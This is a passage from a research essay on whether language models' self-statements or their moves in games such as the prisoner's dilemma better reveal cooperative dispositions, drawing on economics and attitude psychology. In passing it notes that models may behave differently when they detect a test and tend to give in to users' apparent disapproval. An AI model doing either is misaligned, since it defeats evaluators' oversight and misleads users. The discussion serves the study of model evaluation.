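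Beck also discusses the objection that a preference for defecting can't explain a defection if the preference is just a pattern of defections. "It defected because it prefers to defect" would then mean only that it defected because it defects. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) avoids this problem by treating preferences as real phenomena that nobody can observe directly, like electrons.

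### Four explanations of one defection

These objections matter in practice because a single defection can have very different causes. Suppose a model is told to maximize its points in one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The model defects, and here are four possible reasons.

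**Selfishness.** The model cares only about its own points, and defecting earns it more whatever the other player does.

**Conditional cooperation.** The model is willing to cooperate with a cooperator but expects its partner to defect. Suppose it values the 5 points from exploiting a cooperating partner as if they were only 1. Defecting is then worth 1 whatever its partner does, while cooperating is worth 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. The model will cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner cooperates is above one third. With the same values, it defects if its estimate is 30 percent and cooperates if its estimate is 40 percent.

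*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) develops a theory along these lines. It argues that the players' beliefs about each other's altruism, and the robustness of those beliefs to doubt, sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than altruism itself. In the example above, a player whose best estimate is 40 percent might distrust it, act on a more cautious 30 percent, and defect. Doubt lowers only the value of cooperating, because defecting is worth 1 whatever the partner does.

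**Obedience.** The model has no particular wish to come out ahead, but the prompt told it to maximize its points, and defecting does that.

A generous model may misread the order of each pair of payoffs and take its own points for its partner's. Defecting would then seem to give the partner 5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, so the model would defect because it is generous.

A researcher can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. These are the results we would expect if only one of the four causes is at work:

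| Cause | Move it expects from its partner | Its move after seeing its partner cooperate | Its move without the instruction | Its answers about the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Either | Defects | Defects | Right |
| Conditional cooperation | Defection | Cooperates | Defects | Right |
| Obedience | Either | Defects | May cooperate | Right |
| Misreading | Either | Defects | Defects | Wrong |

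Letting the model move second, after its partner has visibly cooperated, separates the conditional cooperator from each of the others. Its expectations no longer matter, because it knows what its partner did. But the model has to move last, because otherwise it might cooperate to encourage the players who come after it. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a 2025 experiment in which players move in sequence, the theory allows a conditional cooperator to do this even after seeing only defection. A selfish player could also do it early in the sequence.

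Removing the instruction separates obedience from selfishness. If the model still defects without any instruction, obedience isn't needed to explain its defection, although the model might be both obedient and selfish. Using the opposite instruction, such as "maximize the total points of both players", would show only that the model can be obedient, because a selfish model that has learned to follow instructions might cooperate too.

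A researcher can distinguish misreading from selfishness and obedience by asking the model how many points each player gets in each of the four outcomes. It's best to ask after the move and in the same conversation, because asking first could lead the model to correct its mistake, and a fresh copy of the model might read the table differently.

Asking the model what move it expected gives us limited information. If it expected cooperation, we can rule out the pessimistic conditional cooperator, but not the other three. If it expected defection, we can't rule out any of the four, because a selfish model can also be pessimistic. The model might also invent the expectation afterward to justify its move.

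Most studies of models don't separate these causes. Li and Shirado, for example, count choosing option A in their prisoner's dilemma as cooperation. This is fine for measuring how often models cooperate, but a low rate could come from selfishness, pessimism or confusion. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximize their points, so obedience is also an obvious explanation. Running each of the four additional tests 50 times would take only 200 short conversations per model.

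### The case for statements

Two of the four tests consist of asking the model something, so statements have some use even for a researcher who cares only about moves. The claim that statements count as the disposition itself is stronger.

One argument for counting statements is that a disposition includes how a model would act in conditions that haven't occurred. Suppose a model's cooperation depends on its partner, the stakes, its instructions, the history of play and the language of the prompt, and that each of these can take four values. This gives 1,024 situations, and playing 50 games in each would take 51,200 games. The statement "I cooperate with anyone who hasn't defected on me" covers all of them. It also covers situations that researchers can't stage, for example because they would harm real people.

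One objection to counting statements is that they are hardest to check where they would be most useful. A partial answer is to draw some of the 1,024 situations at random, compare the statement with the model's moves in those, and trust the statement elsewhere about as far as it matched them. This is reasonable within the range sampled, but it doesn't justify trusting the statement in situations that nobody could have included. It also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

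Statements can also give conditions and reasons. A defection looks the same whether the model is selfish or expects the other player to defect, but "I would have cooperated if I'd expected you to" fits only the second explanation. Sen argues that revealed preference theory assumes too little, because we can learn about preferences from sources other than choices.

The most interesting argument is that a statement can express what an agent endorses even when it acts differently. A smoker who wants to quit isn't lying when she lights a cigarette. Sen tries to capture this by having people rank whole preference rankings, as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes. John Harsanyi had already distinguished a person's ethical preferences from their ordinary ones, but Sen objected that this gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could act on this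 ranking of the outcomes:

exploit the other > cooperate together > defect together > be exploited

and still think it would be better to have this one:

cooperate together > exploit the other > defect together > be exploited

Its moves show only the first ranking. To learn that it places the second one higher, we would probably have to ask.

One reason people who deal with the agent might care which ranking it would like to have is that endorsement might predict how it responds to correction. A researcher could show a model its own defection, ask whether it stands by the move, and then have it play again. If a model that disowns the defection starts to cooperate and keeps cooperating in new games, its statement provided information that the first move didn't. The question would have to be neutral, because models often give in when a user seems to disapprove. To test whether anything lasting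 has changed, the researcher would also have to run the later games in fresh conversations that leave out the model's new promise. Without further training or some form of memory, probably nothing will have changed, which is a difference between models and people who regret what they did.

### Learned phrases

The main argument against counting statements is that a model may have learned to make statements that are unrelated to what it does. Alignment training rewards friendly answers, so "I value cooperation" could be a stock phrase. It could also describe AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts about themselves are no better than their forecasts about AI agents in general, which supports the second explanation.

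A model's statement can't be dismissed just because the model learned the phrase in training. People learn their values too, and the model learned its moves from the same training. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, is the standard answer in game theory textbooks. A language model's move is also just text, often a single letter, and it comes from the same network as the model's self-description. The distinction between deep behavior and shallow talk is therefore much less clear than it is for people, who can make a promise by speaking but may have to spend money to keep it.

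Being generic is a more serious problem. A phrase that nearly every model produces can't help anybody choose between them, even if it's true of some. Generic statements also undermine the argument from endorsement, because if a cooperative and an uncooperative model give the same account of their values, we have little reason to think that either account expresses something particular to that model. A defender of statements could reply that the models may all endorse the same values, since their developers train them toward similar ideals, and differ only in how well they live up to them. This is possible, but we would still need to look at their moves to tell which models are cooperative.

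### Making statements more trustworthy

Another reply is that we could give models a reason to describe themselves accurately. With people, economists do this by paying for good forecasts. A common method gives a penalty of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person cooperates and 0 if not. Suppose someone cooperates 30 percent of the time. If they forecast 90 percent, their average penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. If they forecast 30 percent, it is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, and no other forecast does better. Flattery becomes expensive.

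Promising a model such a payment in the prompt is unlikely to work in the same way, since the model may have no use for the money. The promise might still make it more careful, and a researcher could check this by comparing prompts with and without it. But being careful won't help a model forecast well if it doesn't know how often it cooperates, just as payment won't help a person who doesn't know this about themselves.

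Training is a closer equivalent of payment, because a developer can use the penalty to change the model itself. Training can also supply information the model lacks. Blandfort and Pawar's training made models much better at predicting how often they would answer yes to a kind of question, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to other behaviors. So developers may be able to train accurate forecasts for the kinds of games they can run many times. For situations they can't run, where statements were supposed to have their biggest advantage over moves, they would need the training to carry over, which it hasn't done reliably so far.

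If training can affect the moves as well as the forecasts, the penalty also rewards models for being predictable, whether or not they cooperate. Even with an honest forecast, a model that cooperates with probability p has an average penalty of p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for a model that cooperates half the time and 0 for one that always defects and forecasts that it will. Developers could reduce this problem by recording the moves first and training only the forecasts, but then they would have to check that the model still plays the same way afterward.

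Forecasts, unlike endorsements, can also be checked against an outcome. If a model forecasts that it will cooperate 80 percent of the time, the developer can count how often it does. No later move can disprove a statement that it ought to have cooperated, so the developer can score only how sincere the statement sounds. Training on that score would reward the kind of answer that made people suspicious of models' statements in the first place.

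## Statements and moves as signs of one disposition

Both sides of that dispute treat statements and moves as rival evidence. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell, who denied that LaPiere's hotels were inconsistent, argued that people express a single disposition through both, and that some ways of expressing it are harder than others. On this view, the hotel clerks were prejudiced enough to refuse by letter but not enough to refuse in person. *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research* (Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig, 2010) sums up his position as the claim that gaps between attitudes and behavior are "empirical chimeras".

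### One disposition and several difficulties

Campbell's original version was strict. Anyone who does a difficult act must also do every easier one, much as a student who can integrate can also add. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, prefer a looser version because the strict one leaves no room for error. They use the Rasch model, in which a disposition only changes the probability of an act:

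probability of an act = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − disposition))

The probability is 50 percent when difficulty and disposition are equal. Difficulty covers anything that makes an act more demanding, including money, effort and other people's disapproval. These are the probabilities for three acts and four agents, all with invented values:

| Act | Difficulty | Disposition −3 | Disposition −1 | Disposition 1 | Disposition 3 |
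|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing cooperation | −1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Splitting a pot evenly | 0.5 | 3% | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Making a costly gift that nobody sees | 2 | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

The agent with a disposition of 1 endorses cooperation 88 percent of the time and makes the gift 27 percent of the time. This gap of 61 percentage points doesn't make the agent inconsistent, because the same disposition accounts for both rates. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, likewise suggest that the well-known gap between what people say and what they do may come partly from ignoring how hard the behavior is for them.

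If this is right, the size of the gap between statements and moves is a poor measure of honesty. The gap is largest for agents with middling dispositions and only about 11 points for the agent with a disposition of −3, which rarely claims to be cooperative and almost never cooperates. The thoroughly selfish agent would score better on Andric's "calibration gap" than the fairly cooperative one.

The table also suggests that statements are useful for telling the less cooperative agents apart. The two least cooperative agents differ widely in their endorsements (12 and 50 percent) but hardly differ on the gift. The reverse is true of the two most cooperative agents. If most current models are fairly cooperative by this standard, their questionnaire scores would be close together because the questions are too easy. On Campbell's view, answering a questionnaire is one more act, and usually an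 easy one, whereas revealed preference theory starts from choices alone.

One worry, as with revealed preference, is that a disposition inferred from cooperative acts can't explain those same acts. Campbell himself saw this problem. Kaiser and Wilson address it by estimating the disposition from one set of acts and using it to predict different ones.

They tried this on survey data from the 1984 US presidential election. They used 44 judgments and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to estimate how strongly each respondent favored Reagan, then predicted which candidate the respondent would report having voted for. Their predictions were right for 87 percent of voters, compared with 58 percent had they guessed Reagan every time.

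This forecast is good, but the votes were fairly easy to forecast, because liking a candidate is very close to voting for them and the votes were themselves self-reported. A model with two separate attitudes, one toward each candidate, also fit the data better than a model with a single attitude, although the second attitude barely improved the forecast. Cooperation could likewise be two dispositions, such as generosity and trust.

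### Looking for a reversed order

Under the model, an agent's disposition is the same in all its acts, so it cancels out when we compare two of them, and the act with the lower difficulty must be more probable for every agent. We could therefore refute the model by finding one agent that reliably endorses cooperation more often than it gives and another that reliably gives more often than it endorses cooperation, since no set of difficulties can fit both.

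A single reversal doesn't refute the model, because the agent with a disposition of 1 will sometimes make the gift and decline to endorse cooperation. If the two acts are otherwise independent, this happens 0.27 × 0.12, or about 3 percent, of the time. The agent endorses cooperation and keeps its money 64 percent of the time. The second outcome is therefore about 20 times as likely as the first. This ratio is e³, where 3 is the difference in difficulty between the two acts, and it is the same for all four agents. A researcher can therefore test the model without knowing how cooperative any agent is, by checking whether the ratio is the same in different groups of agents. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel (2018), in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, ask for this sort of independence when measuring attitudes, and use temperature as their standard example of a hidden property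 that scientists measure.

The evidence from people is mixed. Campbell's model predicts that mismatches between what people say and what they do will run mostly in one direction, and they do. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* reports that people who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or go to a cancer screening rarely do so, while 26 to 57 percent of those who intend to do these things don't follow through. But the same review describes a 2004 experiment that went against the model. People could agree to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Under Campbell's model, those who agreed only hypothetically should have had weaker attitudes than those who agreed both times, but they didn't. The review concludes that the question is still open, partly because later studies of 50 environmental behaviors gave the model some support.

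Andric's data seem to contain a reversal of this kind among language models. Of the 24 models, 22 had higher questionnaire scores than rates of altruistic choice. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by less than 5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45 percent on the questionnaire and chose altruistically 62 percent of the time. The Rasch model is wrong if claiming to be altruistic is easier than acting altruistically for 22 models and harder for Llama.

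But this conclusion depends on treating the 45 percent as a rate of endorsement, when it is really an average rating of 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose that Llama gave 32 ratings of 4 and 13 ratings of 3 across its three runs through the questionnaire, after correcting for the items with reversed wording. I.e., it hovered around the middle of the scale. These ratings are invented, but they produce exactly the published score:

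| What counts as endorsing an item | Llama's rate of endorsement |
|---|---|
| A rating of 3 or more | 100% |
| A rating of 4 or more | 71% |
| A rating of 5 or more | 0% |

With either of the first two rules, Llama endorses altruism more often than it chooses it, and the reversal disappears. With the third, the reversal is larger than before. The questionnaire doesn't determine which rule is right, so the test is inconclusive.

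Rescaling can't change the order of the models, though, which gives us another test. If one disposition underlies both measures, models that claim more altruism should also choose it more often, apart from noise. Llama has the lowest questionnaire score of the 24 models, but six others made fewer altruistic choices.

Noise could explain much of this. If all 17 scenarios were equally difficult and repeating them added no information, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.5 points in the choice rates, more than the 8.8 points observed. The scenarios clearly differ in difficulty, which makes the noise smaller than 11.5 points, but it could still account for most of the differences between models. A better test would use yes-or-no statements, count them in the same way as the choices, and include many more of both.

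The evidence against a single scale of promise-keeping is stronger, because the promise-breaking rates in Shi and colleagues' games are all frequencies. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its promises more often in the lake game than in the bar game, while Llama 4 Maverick did the reverse. Even this isn't decisive, because each model played with copies of itself, whose behavior may have made promises harder to keep in one group than in the other.

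### Being in between

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we often shouldn't expect a yes-or-no answer about whether someone has an attitude. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. But she is more surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does. On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to match a certain profile of typical actions, reactions and thoughts. Juliet matches only part of the profile for believing that all races are equally intelligent, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes this or that she doesn't. There is no further fact about what she really believes beyond which parts she matches.

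A model that praises cooperation and then defects would likewise be between having a cooperative disposition and lacking one. In Campbell's model, an agent with a middling disposition usually performs the easier acts and not the harder ones, but Schwitzgebel's account allows any mixture. It even allows the odd profile of a model that keeps its promises when it loses a lot by doing so and breaks them when it would lose little by keeping them.

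This makes the account hard to refute, and it predicts less than Campbell's. But it does imply that further tests will add detail to the profile rather than settle whether the model is cooperative. A company that wants to know whether a model keeps its promises in price negotiations should therefore test it in price negotiations, since a good record elsewhere may not carry over. The label "in between" is little use to the company unless it also knows where the model cooperates and where it doesn't.

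Schwitzgebel's profile is also harder to complete for a model than for Juliet, because it includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, and nobody knows how to check whether a language model has any.

### Different characters for different prompts

Another possibility is that a model answers the questionnaire as one character and plays the game as another. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. In their example, a person playing 20 questions settles on an object before answering, but a model may not, even after generating "I've thought of something." If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may be a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

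Applied to cooperation, this would mean that a model answers a questionnaire about values as a friendly assistant, because such an assistant would plausibly be the one answering. Given only a table of payoffs, the model may act like a player from a game theory textbook. Its claim to be cooperative would not be a lie, and defecting in the game would not break a commitment, because the model made the claim in a different role.

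This view predicts that the setting will matter more than whether the model is speaking or acting. A model's statements and moves should match fairly well in the same setting, even if its statements in an interview are a poor guide to its moves in a game. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers matched their behavior better when both were in the same conversation, which fits this prediction. The models could also have been staying consistent with the earlier text in the conversation, but on the role-play view this is more or less how a character persists.

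One model's results can't distinguish this view from Campbell's. If a model talks and plays less cooperatively when it sees a payoff table, Campbell could say that cooperation is harder in that setting. Results from many models could distinguish the two views, because on Campbell's view the models that are most cooperative in interviews should also be the most cooperative in games. If the models are playing roles, we have no particular reason to expect this, because two models that play the same friendly assistant in interviews may play very different game theorists in games.

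The main weakness of the role-play view is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. Whenever a model's behavior changes, someone can say that a new character appeared. To avoid this, researchers could show the prompts to people who haven't seen the results and ask them to say what sort of character each prompt suggests and predict how cooperative that character will be.

### Judging evidence by its forecasts

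Someone who is considering letting a model negotiate for them has to decide before this dispute is settled. A practical rule is to count something as evidence of the model's disposition if it best predicts the model's consequential behavior in situations nobody has observed yet. It isn't enough to predict more questionnaire answers or to find a formula that fits moves already in the data.

By this rule, a statement, a move or anything else counts as evidence of a disposition only if it helps predict behavior. In Affonso's data, even the name of the company that made a model helped predict its cooperation. The name is evidence of the model's disposition without being part of it, as a patient's age can be evidence of a disease. The rule works less well for rare behavior, because a forecast can be accurate on average and still miss a ruinous betrayal that happens once in a thousand deals.

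Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, have tried this kind of forecasting. They analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game scenarios. From only 5 to 10 scenarios per model, their method forecast the model's behavior in scenarios that it hadn't used, with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70. R² normally means

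R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecast / squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 0.51 means that the forecast removes about half of the squared error. The typical error falls by only about 30%, because √0.49 is 0.70. If a model's cooperation rate usually differs from its average by 30 percentage points, the forecast will usually be off by about 21 points. This is impressive for so few scenarios, but too imprecise to rely on in a single important negotiation. The similarity between the new scenarios and the old ones also matters, because forecasting one prisoner's dilemma from another is much easier than forecasting a contract negotiation.

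The study also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of language models. If the instruction makes cooperation harder for one family and easier for another, this is the kind of reversal that Campbell's model rules out.

Cuhel and colleagues also found that models cooperate with copies of themselves because they infer that a copy's choices will match their own. The models cooperated just as much with strangers whose choices were correlated with theirs. A model that says "I cooperate with copies of myself" could therefore be right about every game against a copy but still misidentify the condition its cooperation depends on. Its statement would then be a poor predictor of how it plays against a stranger who reasons the same way.

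To find out whether statements are worth collecting, researchers could add them to a forecast like this one and see whether it improves. Affonso's set of 38 games would be a good source of behavior, since it is designed for reuse on new models. The researchers could forecast each model's moves in 26 of the games from its moves in eight others, and keep the remaining four in reserve. In separate conversations, they would ask each model what it would do in each of the 26 games. They would also ask what AI agents in general would do, because Blandfort and Pawar found that this question works about as well. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

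| Basis of the forecast | R² in the 26 games |
|---|---|
| Moves in 8 games | 0.51 |
| Moves in 8 games and answers about AI in general | 0.55 |
| Moves in 8 games and both kinds of answers | 0.56 |
| Moves in 12 games | 0.60 |

Here the statements would help, but nearly all of the improvement would come from general knowledge about AI, and the model's answers about itself would add only 0.01. Running the four reserve games would help more than either kind of question, and playing a short game costs about as much as asking about it. The researchers should also fit the forecast without any models from one company and then test it on that company's models. Otherwise it could do well just by recognizing models related to those it was fitted on.

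The real gain from self-predictions may well be that small. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, self-predictions correlated at 0.12 with a model's behavior after controlling for how other models behaved. If they correlated equally well with what the eight games leave unexplained, R² would rise by 0.49 × 0.12², from 0.51 to about 0.517. For R² to reach 0.56, the correlation would have to be about 0.32. The gain could be larger in cooperation games, which their study didn't include.

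The same experiment could also help decide between Campbell's view and the role-play view. If a single disposition produces both statements and moves, ordinary questionnaire answers should improve the forecast most when it is based on only one or two games, and less as the researchers add more. If models play different characters, answers from an interview should add little even when there are few games, but answers to the same questions should help more when the researchers ask them right after showing the payoff table and then have a fresh copy of the model play the game.
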